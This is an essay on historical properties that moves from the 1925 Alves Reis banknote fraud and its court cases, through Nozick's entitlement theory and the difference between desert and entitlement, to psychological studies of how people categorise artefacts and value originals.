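In 1922 the Bank of Portugal, a private company with the exclusive right to issue the country's banknotes, hired the London printer Waterlow & Sons to produce a new 500-escudo note. It had a portrait of the navigator Vasco da Gama and was worth a little over £5. Waterlow printed 600,000 of them and kept the plates.

Artur Virgílio Alves Reis worked out his scheme in prison in 1924. According to Wigan (2004), in *The Effects of the 1925 Portuguese Bank Note Crisis*, he had noticed that nobody could exchange escudos for gold or silver, so a new note cost the bank only the printing, and that no department of the bank was responsible for catching repeated serial numbers. He had also read a speech in which Francisco Cunha Leal, a former prime minister, said that the bank sometimes had notes printed in secret, without entering them in its books or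 informing the government, so a secret order would seem plausible.

Reis forged contracts in which the bank allowed the government of Angola, then a Portuguese colony, to have notes made, and in which the government passed this power to him. In December 1924 his associate Karel Marang, a Dutch businessman, took the papers to Sir William Waterlow, the printer's chairman. Marang said that the bank's directors were divided over the plan and that all letters had to go through him. Waterlow's agent in Lisbon warned that the bank had no right to issue notes for the colonies. Sir William asked for the governor's permission, and Reis forged that too. Sir William also wrote directly to the bank, but the letter never arrived, according to *The Portuguese Banknote Case*, an article by the auction house Spink.

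Waterlow delivered 200,000 notes in February and March 1925. A second order, for 380,000, followed between August and November, according to *A Colossal Fraud*, a 1939 newspaper account. The total of 580,000 matches the one in Casemine's *Waterlow & Sons Ltd v. Banco de Portugal*, a summary of the court case. Together the notes had a face value of about £3 million. Waterlow charged £1,500 for the first 200,000.

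These notes were genuine by Goodman's test for etchings, since they came from the right plates. The right firm printed them by the same physical process it used for the bank's own notes, and its staff believed the order was proper. The only difference was that the bank had not decided to have them made.

Reis hired freelance dealers to buy foreign currency on the black market with the notes. He had others deposit notes at suburban bank branches and withdraw genuine money from the same banks' head offices. When a suspicious bank manager sent one of the notes to the Bank of Portugal, the Bank replied that it was perfectly good. In June Reis opened a bank and began buying shares in the Bank of Portugal, which alone could start proceedings against people who counterfeited its notes. According to Wigan, Reis held 10,000 of the 45,000 voting shares he needed in early November.

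### How the numbers gave the notes away

Each genuine note had a serial number that began with one of 30 prefixes, with 20,000 notes to a prefix. Reis had to reconstruct the system from notes he found in circulation, and he made mistakes. Spink reports that 90,000 notes in the first delivery had prefixes that the bank had never used, so Reis didn't dare to spend them. The rest repeated the numbers of genuine notes, so each unauthorised note that Reis could safely spend was a copy of a particular genuine note, including its number.

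In late November the newspaper *O Século* asked how Reis's bank could make enormous loans without attracting deposits. Around the same time, a teller at a money-changing firm in Porto grew suspicious because he was receiving brand-new notes out of numerical order. Luís Alberto Campos e Sá, an expert on counterfeiting, examined notes that seemed completely genuine and found that some shared serial numbers. Banco de Portugal's *Notas e Moedas* (2010) dates the first such find to 5 December. By the end of that weekend officials had found four matching pairs.

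Because the bank was known never to use a serial number twice, two notes with the same number proved that at least one was unauthorised, but not which one. Either note would have passed inspection by itself, but comparing the two exposed the fraud.

On 7 December the bank announced that it was withdrawing every note of the design. Until 26 December it exchanged both genuine and unauthorised notes for other money if the holder had acted in good faith. It did not exchange a batch known as "shrimp notes", which had turned pink when the conspirators soaked them in citric acid to remove the smell of fresh ink.

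Spink reports that by 16 December the public had handed in 715,577 notes, although the authorised issue was only 600,000. The bank could therefore know that at least 115,577 were unauthorised without being able to identify any of them. Wigan gives about 115,000 as the number of notes withdrawn, but this appears to be the excess over 600,000. The final count of unauthorised notes was 209,718, or roughly one in four of the notes in circulation if all the genuine ones were still in use.

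The notes were not perfect duplicates. According to the Banco de Portugal, Waterlow's technicians could separate the authorised notes from the unauthorised ones exactly, using security features known only to the printer and the bank. The claim that experts could not tell them apart is true only of the first days of the crisis. If the duplicates had been perfect, the bank could have relied only on its count and its records, and records help only if nobody with an interest in the answer can alter them.

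### Face value or printing cost?

The Bank of Portugal sued Waterlow for breach of contract. Waterlow accepted that it had broken an implied promise not to use the plates without the bank's authority. The dispute was therefore about how much the bank had lost, and three courts each gave a different answer.

| Court | Basis of the award | Award |
|---|---|---|
| High Court, 1931 | Face value, less recoveries and £80,000 because the bank could have learned sooner how to tell the notes apart | £569,421 |
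| Court of Appeal, 1931 | Estimated loss up to 10 December, when the majority thought the bank could have told the notes apart | £300,000 |
| House of Lords, 1932 | Face value for the whole exchange, plus printing, less recoveries | £610,392 |

The final figure can be checked. Casemine gives the number of unauthorised notes exchanged as 207,706, but the sum that the Lords awarded fits the 209,718 in the other accounts. At 96 escudos to the pound, with £6,541 for printing and £488,430 recovered from the conspirators, the loss to the nearest pound was

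$$\frac{209{,}718 \times 500}{96} + 6{,}541 - 488{,}430 = 610{,}392.$$

Waterlow argued that the bank had lost only the cost of printing replacement notes, because a holder who presented an escudo note could demand only another escudo note. Lord Justice Scrutton agreed in the Court of Appeal. *Banco de Portugal v. Waterlow & Sons Ltd* (1931), an article in the New Zealand Law Journal, quotes his remark that there was no evidence that the extra genuine notes had caused anyone a loss. Two of the five Law Lords took the same view and would have awarded £8,922.

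The other judges replied that the notes could buy goods, gold and foreign currency because the Bank of Portugal backed them. Each time the bank issued a note, it gave up that note's purchasing power. In the exchange it had issued good notes and received what Lord Justice Greer called "worthless notes". The majority in the Lords added that every note was a liability for its full amount, and that the bank had taken on this liability for nothing.

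If a fire had destroyed a crate of unissued notes in the bank's vault, the bank's loss would have been the cost of paper and ink, since it could have printed more. A note gives no one a claim and is not money until the bank issues it, so the bank's actual loss depended on what it did with the new notes rather than on what they were made of.

Economists were less sure that the bank was the loser. The conspirators had obtained goods and currency worth about £1.1 million, so somebody must have lost as much. *A Colossal Fraud* describes a book on the case by Sir Cecil Kisch, who thought that the public had paid through higher prices and that most of the money recovered was pure gain to the bank, or partly to the state. *Great Bank Fraud* reported in 1933 on an address to New Zealand economists by W. H. Cocker, who tentatively suggested that Waterlow should have paid the Portuguese government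 on behalf of the whole population.

Wigan uses a round figure of 200,000 notes to calculate that the fraud increased Portugal's base money (notes in circulation plus the banks' reserves) by 5.9 per cent, an amount equal to 0.88 per cent of the country's output in 1925. He concludes that inflation would have been lower without the fraud, although the data are too poor to estimate firmly by how much. The increase outlasted the unauthorised notes because the bank exchanged them for genuine ones and did nothing to remove the excess. The notes' effect on prices did not depend on who had ordered them, since shopkeepers had accepted them like any others.

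### Achievement and authorisation

A forged Vermeer and one of Reis's notes each lack a history that people assume they have. To be genuine, the painting had to be Vermeer's own work. Reis's notes came from the same printers as the genuine ones, but the bank had not authorised them. It would not have mattered which of the bank's officers did so, or whether he had any talent.

This difference affects whether anyone can fix the fault. Vermeer died in 1675, and nothing can now turn a van Meegeren forgery into a Vermeer. The Bank of Portugal still existed in December 1925 and could have announced that it would treat the extra notes as its own. They would have been valid from that day, although the bank would still not have ordered them. Reis may have seen this advantage, since he was trying to buy the bank whose authority he had forged.

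The bank could also compensate a holder with a substitute, since someone who handed in a 500-escudo note had no reason to object to different paper of the same value. A museum that borrowed *The Milkmaid* and returned *The Lacemaker* would not have returned what it borrowed, even though both are genuine Vermeers. Being a genuine banknote requires a type of history that hundreds of thousands of notes share, while a collector often wants the product of one particular history.

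As with the diploma, a record that the bank issued a note doesn't make the note genuine if the bank never issued it. A genuine note can also lack a record. If Cunha Leal was right, some of the bank's own notes were missing from its books, but they were still genuine because the bank had issued them.

Both frauds harmed genuine things. Critics who trusted van Meegeren's pictures misjudged real Vermeers, and the bank had to withdraw all 600,000 of its own notes because nobody could tell them from Reis's.

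### Were Reis's notes money?

Reis's notes clearly weren't genuine. Whether they were money is harder to decide, because people could spend them for most of 1925.

John Searle gave the best-known philosophical account of money in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), which argues that institutions depend on rules of the form "X counts as Y in C". For example, bills that the Bureau of Engraving and Printing issues under the authority of the US Treasury (X) count as money (Y) in the United States (C). The rule works only because people collectively accept it. If they all stopped, even a properly issued bill would no longer be money.

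On this account, people need to accept the rule, but they don't have to accept each note. Searle imagined a dollar bill that falls from the printing press into a crack in the floor. Nobody ever uses it or thinks about it, but it is still money. A counterfeit that circulates for years is never money, even if everyone who handles it believes it is. By the same reasoning, Reis's notes were never money in Portugal, because the Bank of Portugal had not issued them.

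Searle's condition is historical, since whether a note is money depends partly on who ordered it. But he also requires a rule that people accept now. A genuine Vasco da Gama note forgotten in a drawer had the same history in January 1926 as before, but it was no longer money because the bank had withdrawn the whole series.

Barry Smith pointed out that a good deal of money has no physical X to fit Searle's formula "X counts as Y". A bank balance, for example, is not a piece of paper or metal that counts as money. Searle conceded that entries in a bank's computer represent money but are not themselves money. The question of origin still arises, because an entry can be unauthorised just as a note can.

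In *What Is Money?* (2011), J. P. Smit, Filip Buekens and Stan du Plessis reject more of Searle's account, arguing that actions and incentives are enough to explain money, without any collectively assigned status. A seller accepts a note because she expects other people to accept it from her. In the summer of 1925, a shopkeeper in Porto had the same reason to take one of Reis's notes as to take a genuine one. She would have been right, since she could have spent the note the next day or exchanged it at the bank in December. If that is all there is to being money, Reis's notes were money while they circulated, and being money is a present relational property.

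A defender of Searle can reply that people accepted the notes only because they were wrong about where the notes came from. A seller who knew that Reis had ordered a note would have refused it. This is true, but it shows only that people's present beliefs about the past affect what they will accept. If nobody had ever discovered the fraud, the beliefs and the incentives could have lasted as long as the paper did. On the incentive account, Reis committed fraud in making and spending the notes, but the notes had no defect as money.

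The people who dealt with the case needed both ideas. Wigan adds Reis's notes to the official figure for Portugal's base money in 1925 because he wants to explain what happened to prices, which any accepted note can affect. Greer called the same notes worthless because they gave their holders no claim on the bank. A shopkeeper needs only notes that other people will accept, but a central bank that wants to limit how much money it issues has to care who ordered them.

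## What separates an earned status from one that is merely held?

Nadia and Ruth each hold a diploma in surveying from the same university. The registrar signed both diplomas in the same week, the register lists both women as having passed in June, and they can map a hillside equally accurately. But Ruth was ill on the day of the examination, and a clerk mistakenly recorded her as having passed. She had worked through a practice paper at home the week before and now remembers it as the real one, so nobody, including Ruth, knows about the mistake.

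Only Nadia earned her diploma, although Ruth's also came from the proper office and nobody lied to get it. The two women have the same skill, which is an intrinsic property or close to one, because a duplicate of either could survey just as well. They also have the same entry in the register, which is a present relational property, because a clerk could remove it this afternoon without going near them. Having earned the diploma is a historical property, because if we changed only what happened on one morning in June and left the present exactly as it is, Ruth would have earned hers too.

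An examiner could test Ruth's skill tomorrow, and anyone can look up her entry, but neither check would reveal the clerk's mistake. Even if she would have passed had she been well, that is not equivalent to earning the diploma. The best-known argument against reasoning from what would have happened to what was earned comes from a theory of property.

### Gift and theft

Nozick argues in "Distributive Justice", from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), that whether people's holdings are just depends on how they got them. A person can become entitled to an unowned thing by acquiring it in the right way, or to an owned thing by receiving it from someone entitled to it through a legitimate transfer, such as a sale or a gift. A third principle covers correcting past injustices.

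The legitimacy of each transfer depends on the ones before it. In an example from Essential Scholars (2023), Smith steals Brown's car and gives it to Jones. Jones isn't entitled to the car, even if she accepted it honestly, because Smith had no right to give it away.

Nozick compared just transfers with valid steps in a proof, but noted a difference. If someone could deduce a statement from true premises, it is true even if nobody ever does. But a thief isn't entitled to keep money just because his victims could have given it to him. Nozick wrote that justice in holdings "depends upon what actually has happened". Likewise, Ruth hasn't earned her status, because she could have passed but didn't.

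Nozick contrasted his view with what he called current time-slice principles, which judge a distribution only by who has what at a given moment. Suppose Brown has £100 and Smith has £20, and both got their money honestly. £40 then moves from Brown to Smith.

| How the £40 moved | Brown now has | Smith now has | Verdict of a principle of equal shares | Verdict of Nozick's theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
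| Brown gave it | £60 | £60 | Just | Just |
| Smith stole it | £60 | £60 | Just | Unjust |

A principle of equal shares can't separate the two rows. It even counts the theft as an improvement, since the shares were unequal before.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* gives another example of what a table of holdings can leave out. In one of three distributions, A, B and C have incomes of 4, 22 and 13. This distribution has the highest total, so a theory that maximises total income selects it. We then learn that A is B's slave and C is the overseer. The example is a good objection to judging distributions by incomes alone, but it doesn't show that justice is historical. Slavery is a present relation between A and B, so we could condemn it without considering the past. Brown and Smith make a better test because their present relations can be the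 same in both rows.

### Patterns over time

Nozick called a principle patterned if it makes people's shares vary with some natural feature, such as their merit, need or intelligence. Distribution by moral merit is both patterned and historical, because merit depends on what people have done. Distribution by IQ is also patterned, but it isn't historical. Nozick's own theory is historical but not patterned, because people who are free to give presents, place bets and leave bequests will end up with shares that follow no single feature.

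Schmidtz (2006) argues in *Nozick* that someone who favours a pattern need not be looking at a single moment. In his example, two families, the Smiths and the Joneses, have the same jobs at the same factory. The Joneses started three years earlier, so they get each seniority rise three years before the Smiths do. An egalitarian who looks at one payday finds that the Joneses earn more. An egalitarian who compares whole careers may find no inequality, yet is still applying a patterned principle. In *My Dinner with Nozick*, Schmidtz (2024) credits Nozick with teaching egalitarians to ask how people are treated over time.

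Looking at a longer period isn't enough to detect a theft, however. Nozick saw this, and grouped principles that add up holdings over time with the time-slice ones, under the name of end-result or end-state principles. If we write each distribution as a pair, with Brown's money first, both the gift and the theft produce the sequence

$$D_0 = (100, 20), \qquad D_1 = (60, 60).$$

Any rule that scores only $D_0$ and $D_1$ must treat the two cases alike, even though it takes the past into account. To tell them apart, a rule needs information about what Brown and Smith did between the two distributions. Even a lifetime record of Brown's bank balances would not contain that information, just as a full set of Ruth's register entries would not show whether she was in the examination hall.

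Nozick's main argument that the justice of a distribution depends on its history uses the example of the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. He starts from whichever distribution the reader thinks is just. Over a season, a million fans each choose to pay Chamberlain 25 cents to watch him play, and he ends up with $250,000. Nozick asks how the result could be unjust if the fans were entitled to their money and gave it freely. Vallentyne (2011), in *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice*, replies that this depends on what rights the fans had over their money. If nobody had ever had a right to more than one and a half times the average holding, and anything above that belonged to the king, the fans could pass on only that limited right. Chamberlain would then owe the king the excess, although every payment was voluntary and valid. Vallentyne agrees with Nozick that rights depend on the past,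 but he objects that we can't tell what people own from a series of free choices unless we know what rights they started with.

### Deserving, being entitled and earning

So far "entitled" has meant having a moral right to something, but philosophers also use the word more narrowly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert*, people are entitled to something in this narrower sense if they meet the condition for receiving it under an institution's rules. A customer who buys a defective product is entitled to a refund if the seller gave a guarantee. Deserving something requires no such rule. If a rich man leaves everything to a cruel grandchild and nothing to a kind one, the cruel grandchild is entitled to the fortune, but the kind one may deserve it. An athlete who has trained for years may deserve a chance to compete even if the organisers cancel the event and no rule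 entitles her to one.

According to Babcock, Nozick took the distinction from Joel Feinberg. Feinberg also added eligibility as a minimum qualification. In a US presidential election, a natural-born citizen aged 35 or over is eligible, an honest and capable candidate with a good programme may deserve to win, and whoever wins a majority of the electoral votes is entitled to the office.

Ruth was eligible for the diploma because she had enrolled and completed the course. She may well deserve it, because she studied as hard as Nadia and knows as much. But the university grants diplomas to people who pass the examination, and Ruth didn't, so she isn't entitled to hers. A candidate who had read only one chapter and passed because she happened to get a question on it would be entitled to her pass, though she wouldn't much deserve it.

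Schmidtz (2006), in *Deserving and Earning*, points out that nobody has earned a pay cheque until she has done the work, even if she is certain to do it. He suggests that deserving has more to do with a person's character and earning with her work. This would explain why we can think well of Ruth and still deny that she earned the diploma.

Desert and entitlement both normally depend on past events. The customer needs to have bought the goods under a guarantee, and the student needs to have done good work. Future benefits can't replace these events, so an innocent man doesn't deserve punishment even if punishing him would have good results. Some philosophers explain this by saying that people can deserve things only for what they are responsible for, and he isn't responsible for the fact that punishing him would be useful. Many also hold that a person can't deserve something before she has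 the feature that makes her deserve it, and therefore that nobody deserves punishment for a crime they haven't committed yet.

Desert doesn't always depend on what someone did beforehand, though. A child who falls ill deserves his parents' care because he is ill now. Schmidtz (2008), in *How to Deserve*, also argues that people can come to deserve something by what they do after they receive it. He imagines two students who win scholarships through a clerical error. One works hard, while the other spends the year at parties and is expelled for cheating. When we look back and conclude that only the first student deserved the scholarship, we are thinking of what she did with it, not what she did before she received it.

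The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* reports the objection that what someone deserves now must depend on a fact about her now, not on her future performance. Schmidtz can avoid part of this objection because he says the good student's later work settles a debt and doesn't change what was true on the day of the award. His account suits opportunities better than certificates. If Ruth has a distinguished career, people may say she deserved her start in the profession, but if she never took the required examination, her career can't change that.

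John Rawls argued that nobody deserves her natural talents or the family that helped form her character. If a person had to deserve everything that contributed to her success, Nadia would not deserve her diploma, since she did nothing to deserve a good memory. Schmidtz calls this requirement the "big bang" theory of desert, because people would have to deserve the whole history of the universe up to their birth. On his view, Nadia deserves credit for working hard simply because she did work hard, so the relevant history is fairly short and examiners can investigate it.

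### Owners, patients, presidents and promises

Owning something differs from possessing it in the same way that earning a diploma differs from holding one. Ownership requires a past event, either a valid transfer or, if nobody owned the thing before, a first acquisition. In Vallentyne's example, he has a right to a car if he bought it from its rightful owner but not if he stole it, even though he possesses it in both cases.

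A status can be acquired without wrongdoing and still not be earned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from G. A. Cohen in which a rolling pin rolls out of one man's kitchen and down the hill into another's, where the second man mistakes it for one he lost long ago. Nobody has acted unjustly, so Cohen thought Nozick's theory would have to give the second man the pin. The encyclopedia answers that a transfer requires some informed and voluntary dealing between the two men, which never took place. Ruth's diploma reached her in much the same way.

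Ownership can also depend on present circumstances. Nozick held that the owner of a desert water hole may not charge whatever he likes if all the others dry up, even if he did nothing to cause it. He still acquired the water hole legitimately, but his rights have shrunk because his neighbours now have nowhere else to drink.

With consent, the past event is a person's agreement, given before the act and without force or fraud. A boxer who agreed to a match has waived his right not to be hit on the nose, but an identical punch in the street violates that right. Suppose two patients have identical scars from the same successful operation, and both are glad they had it. If only one agreed beforehand, the surgeon wronged the other, even if that patient would have said yes. Similarly, a thief wrongs his victims even if they might have given him what he took. A signature on a form is only a record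 of consent, so if a nurse forged it, the patient still hasn't consented.

A democratic mandate requires an election in which people voted and officials counted the votes properly. High approval in this week's polls depends only on how the public regards a president now, so she could have it after stuffing the ballot boxes. She would still lack a mandate, even if she would have won an honest election.

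Some people doubt that a government's right to rule depends on its origins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a gang that seizes a state built on years of murder and plunder, immediately comes to respect rights, and from then on only protects people. It seems reasonable to judge this state mainly by how it behaves now, which is a good objection to making legitimacy depend on history alone. But the reformed gang still has no mandate, because nobody voted for it.

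A person keeps a promise only if she made one and then did what she promised. Two shopkeepers each refund £50 for a broken kettle. One had guaranteed it, and the other is just being kind. Both customers get the same refund, but only the first shopkeeper has kept a promise. The second has arguably been more generous, so a historical property is not always the better one to have.

### When the effects are the same

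Someone who judges only by results can agree that Ruth didn't earn her diploma and still ask why it matters. She thinks we care about such histories because of what usually follows from them. Exams give students a reason to study and give employers information that would be expensive for them to collect. If people could take each other's property, they would work, save and trust each other less. In a passage that Babcock quotes, Feinberg allowed that incentives might justify unequal incomes even where desert did not, because the incentives might create so much wealth that the smallest share would be larger than an equal share of a poorer society's output.

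This is a good explanation of why institutions keep track of the past. To find out whether it is the whole explanation, we need cases in which the effects are equal. Ruth's case is nearly one. If nobody ever discovers the mistake, her maps are as good as Nadia's, and no student studies any less, then her employers and clients have lost nothing. The university has certified something false, and Nadia has an achievement that Ruth lacks, but little seems to have gone wrong.

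The theft is a harder case for the end-result theorist. Suppose Brown never checks his bank account. In one version of the story, he sends Smith £40 and forgets about it. In the other, he goes to sleep and Smith uses Brown's password to take the £40. Smith buys the same coat in both versions, and within a month of the theft he sincerely believes that the money was a present. An end-result theorist has to say that the two versions are equally just. Many people will disagree, because the money was Brown's to give and in the second version Smith took that decision away from him.

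She could reply that our reactions developed in a world where thefts do have bad effects, and that we can't switch them off for the sake of a story. This may well be why people react as they do, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. She could also count the theft itself as a bad part of the outcome. That is consistent, but her score then depends on what Smith did as well as on the final state. She has moved from $u(s_T)$ to $U(h)$ and accepted her opponent's main point.

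The history also matters more to some people than to others. An employer who wants accurate maps can treat the examination only as evidence of skill, like the diner who cares only about a wine's taste. But Nadia would feel cheated if she learned that the clerk's mistake had been about her.

One can accept that history matters without accepting Nozick's stronger claim that history settles who should have what. *Nozick, Need and Charity* (Russell, 1987) argues that goods people can't live decently without, such as medical care, should go to those who need them. Nozick had objected that by this reasoning barbers would have to serve whoever most needed a haircut. Russell answers that a person without a haircut suffers no serious harm. On his account, a sick person's claim to treatment rests on her present condition, so how she came to have so little money is irrelevant.

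### Putting it right afterwards

Some statuses seem to be conferred after the event. If an employee signs a contract for a company without authority, the company can often ratify it, which means adopting it as its own. Courts then usually treat the signature as though the company had authorised it from the start, although they generally won't let a ratification take away rights that other people acquired in the meantime. This rule is about how to treat the contract, and it doesn't change the historical fact that nobody had approved the contract on the day it was signed.

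A pardon works differently, because it removes some or all of the legal penalties for a crime without adopting the crime as anyone's own act. A pardoned thief has still stolen something. If an appeal court instead quashes a conviction because the person was innocent, it corrects a false record of what that person did.

An honorary degree is a real status that its holder can have without sitting any examinations. It is still a historical status, because the university must have conferred it. If actors staged the same ceremony, nobody would receive a degree. Ratification and pardon also depend on an official decision. When an authority grants a status late, it adds a new event to the history, and the status depends on that event from then on. The Bank of Portugal could have adopted Reis's notes in this way.

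The victim of a theft has a similar power. If Brown finds out and tells Smith to keep the £40, Smith is entitled to it from that day, although he stole it. If Brown wants it back, Nozick's third principle requires Smith to return it, even though this makes their shares unequal again. To apply that principle, we have to know what happened, and often what would have happened without the injustice. Nozick admitted that he knew of no thorough treatment of such questions, including how many generations back a claim can go.

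If the university discovers the clerk's mistake, it can cancel Ruth's diploma, or change its rules and grant her one for what she knows. It could also give her an honorary degree for her later work. None of these would make it true that she passed in June. She can also sit the next examination, and if she passes, she will have earned a diploma with a later date.

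## Which concepts that people use as goals are historical?

Whether Ruth passed her examination depends entirely on what happened one morning in June. Most things people ask for are less clear-cut. Someone who asks for a chair, a sculpture or a home-cooked meal may or may not care where it came from, and we can't tell from the request alone. Psychologists have studied this by telling people about objects with unusual pasts and asking them, depending on the experiment, what such an object is, what it is worth or whether a copy could replace it.

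### What makes something a chair?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses artefacts in the sense of objects that somebody made intentionally for a purpose. In 1996 the psychologist Paul Bloom proposed that the maker's intention also decides what kind of artefact an object is. *Artifacts and Original Intent* (Barrett, Laurence and Margolis, 2008) sets out his reasons. Clocks can be round, digital or shaped like footballs, so appearance can't be what makes something a clock. Telling the time can't be either, because a broken clock is still a clock, and a shadow on a tree may show the time without being one. Bloom concluded that a chair is something that somebody made to be a chair. The maker need not have wanted anyone to sit on it, since an artist could make a chair purely for display.

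If Bloom is right, being a chair is a historical property, and a log that the sea had worn into exactly the same shape as a chair would not be one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett disagreed. He thought users decide what an artefact is, and that its inventor is "just another user".

Even young children pay some attention to intentions. Susan Gelman and Bloom told three-year-olds about a newspaper that was folded into the shape of a hat. The children were more likely to call it a hat rather than paper if they heard that someone had folded it on purpose. When children learn the name of an unfamiliar object, they usually extend it to other things of the same shape. In *Children's reliance on creator's intent in extending names for artifacts* (2003), Diesendruck, Markson and Bloom showed three-year-olds two objects of the same shape, told them that someone had intended the objects to be different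 kinds of thing, and explained why the shapes were the same anyway. The children then stopped relying on shape.

Intentions also seem to matter when an object doesn't work. *How Children And Adults Name Broken Objects* (2002) compared objects that had broken with objects that seemed useless by design. Ten-year-olds and adults were more likely to count a broken object as a member of its kind. Younger children did not make this distinction in the first two of the paper's four studies.

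Barrett and colleagues tested whether people also judge in this way outside rich countries where factory-made goods are common. They interviewed 24 adults among the Shuar, who live in small villages in the Ecuadorian Amazon and still make many of their tools and much of their furniture by hand. They gave the same stories to 108 students in Sheffield. In one story, a man uses string to make an object for catching fish. A river carries it away, and another man finds it, hangs it between two trees and from then on always uses it to rest in. Participants had to say whether the object was a fishing net or a hammock.

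The Shuar chose the maker's category in 73.6 per cent of their answers, and the students did so in 62.0 per cent. Both figures are clearly above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but the difference between them could be due to chance. In the versions where everyone in the finder's village used string objects for resting, both figures fell by less than five points, which could also be due to chance.

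The preference was weaker than these averages suggest. Nearly half of the students chose the maker's category in half of their stories or fewer. The question also named the two categories in a fixed order, and students chose the maker's category 69.3 per cent of the time when it came first but only 51.0 per cent when it came second. Barrett and colleagues add that a forced choice may exaggerate a slight tendency, because it gives people no way to say that there is no answer to what the object "really" is. In an earlier experiment by Adee Matan and Susan Carey, about 80 per cent of answers favoured the maker, but only 16 adults took part.

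### Names depend on the conversation

Barbara Malt and Steven Sloman (2007) argued from four experiments that history does not fix an artefact's kind at all. In one story, an object made as a tea kettle is later used as a watering can, and a character has to mention it to someone else. Participants found both names acceptable, and their preference depended on how long the second use had lasted, which use the listener knew about, and how much the object looked like an ordinary kettle or watering can.

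Malt and Sloman asked other participants what such objects really were. The maker's intention mattered more for this question, though not in every story, and the answers still depended on the same details. Malt and Sloman concluded that an object's history is an important part of how people think and talk about it, but isn't an essence, meaning an underlying nature that makes the object a member of its kind.

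Bloom (2007), in *More than words*, describes the disagreement as one between his theory of how people categorise artefacts and their theory that communicative goals determine names. The two theories could both be true if people sometimes call a thing by a name that doesn't fit its kind. For example, a host might point to an upturned crate and say "take that chair" without believing that the crate is a chair. But this reply doesn't explain why details of the conversation also affected what people said the objects really were.

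The ordinary idea of art seems just as loose. The Experimental Philosophy Blog describes studies that varied whether somebody had created an object intentionally, whether it was beautiful and whether institutions recognised it. Participants treated none of the three as necessary for being art. Some called an object art even though nobody had made it intentionally.

Malt and Sloman's result is more useful for interpreting goals than a theory of what makes something a chair, because a request is also part of a conversation. A hotel guest who asks reception for another chair wants something to sit on. A dealer who orders a Shaker chair wants one made by members of the Shaker religious community. Both use the word "chair", but only the dealer's goal is historical, because it depends on who made the chair.

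### What people would pay for an original

An object's history more clearly affects how much people think it is worth. George Newman and Paul Bloom ran five experiments on this for *Art and authenticity* (2012), using stories about duplicated originals. Jarrett (2012) describes two of them in *The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork*. In the first, 180 people estimated the value of two paintings of the same covered bridge. Half read that two artists had painted the same scene by coincidence, and they tended to value the pictures similarly. The others read that the second artist had seen the first picture and copied it. They valued the first picture especially highly and the copy especially low, although both groups saw the same two pictures.

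In the second experiment, 256 people read about either a sculptor making a bronze or a craftsman making a piece of furniture. The maker worked either with his hands or mostly with machinery. Handwork raised the value of the sculpture much more than that of the furniture, and it mattered most when the sculptor had made only one.

Newman and Bloom give two explanations for their results. People value an original as a performance, meaning a unique creative act. People also believe in contagion, the idea that an object takes on a special quality through physical contact with a person.

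In *Individualism and the Extended-Self*, Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues (2014) asked 241 people in the United States and India to imagine that physicists had built a machine that makes copies physically identical to the originals. Each participant considered either a painting by a famous artist, a sweater once owned by President John F. Kennedy, a dinosaur bone or a moon rock. They estimated what the original and the copy were worth, and rated how much they would like to own each and whether it belonged in a museum. The researchers combined the three answers into a score out of 100.

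| Object | US, original | US, copy | India, original | India, copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting | 76 | 39 | 70 | 57 |
| Kennedy's sweater | 79 | 29 | 60 | 49 |
| Dinosaur bone | 84 | 44 | 73 | 45 |
| Moon rock | 80 | 49 | 76 | 44 |

Every original scored higher than its copy, although the gap for the sweater in India could be due to chance. The gap was much larger in the United States for the painting and the sweater, but did not differ significantly between the countries for the bone and the rock. Gjersoe and colleagues suggest that people in more individualistic cultures care more about objects connected with a particular person.

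Indian participants might not have known or cared about Kennedy, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 609 people and a sweater that had belonged to each participant's favourite living celebrity. This time the Indian participants also valued the original above the copy, but the difference between the countries remained.

The copies kept between 36 and 82 per cent of the original's score, so participants seem to have valued both what the object was like and where it came from. Many everyday goals are likewise only partly about the past. Someone who wants Kennedy's sweater, for example, may also want a sweater to wear, which a copy would provide.

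### When a copy can take the original's place

A person who has lost something may want that very thing back, not just something of equal value. In *Are artworks more like people than artifacts?* (2014), George Newman, Daniel Bartels and Rosanna Smith studied when people accept a replacement as the same thing. In their first study, as Yale Daily News describes it, 37 participants read about a man who makes an object by pouring plastic into a mould, later finds it deteriorating, and has to make it again from the same mould. Some participants read that the object was a work of art and others that it was a tool. Hyperallergic's *Why Artworks Are Like People* reports that people were less likely to see the duplicate as a continuation of the original if it was art, though they were more willing to do so if the artist had made the duplicate himself. The sample was small, but the two versions of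 the story differed only in what they called the object.

In the second study, 303 adults read about a painting called *Dawn*. Mould damaged it, a gallery hired a different artist to duplicate it, and the original did not survive. The researchers varied whether the first artist had painted the picture himself or given instructions to an assistant, whether the design was his own, and whether he was proud of the picture or thought he had sold out by making it for a hotel lobby. Only the first of these had a strong effect. Participants were more likely to deny that the duplicate was *Dawn* if the first artist had painted the original himself.

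*Beliefs about Experiencing and Destroying Art* (Marsh and Hick, 2014) seems at first to show the opposite. Marsh and Hick asked 62 people to imagine being a villain who wants to stop anyone from ever experiencing a famous work again. Only about 10 per cent thought destroying the original *Mona Lisa* or Michelangelo's *David* would be enough. About half thought the villain would also have to destroy every copy and photograph, and the memories of everyone who knew what the work looked like.

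But the question was about experiencing the work, and a photograph does let people see something of the *Mona Lisa*. In a second experiment with 32 people, Marsh and Hick asked directly whether a work still existed after someone had destroyed the original. Nearly everyone said the novels, poems and songs did, but far fewer said the painting and the sculpture did. Most people therefore seem to share Nelson Goodman's view that copies can preserve a poem but not a painting.

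### Does the past matter, or something it supposedly left behind?

A sceptic can accept these results and still deny that anyone values history for its own sake. On this view, people treat an object's origin as a sign of some quality it has now. The quality may be real but hard to see, such as better joints in a handmade table, or it may be imaginary. If a collector wants Kennedy's sweater because she thinks something of Kennedy is still in the wool, she wants a present property the sweater doesn't have. She should be just as happy with a duplicate once she learns this.

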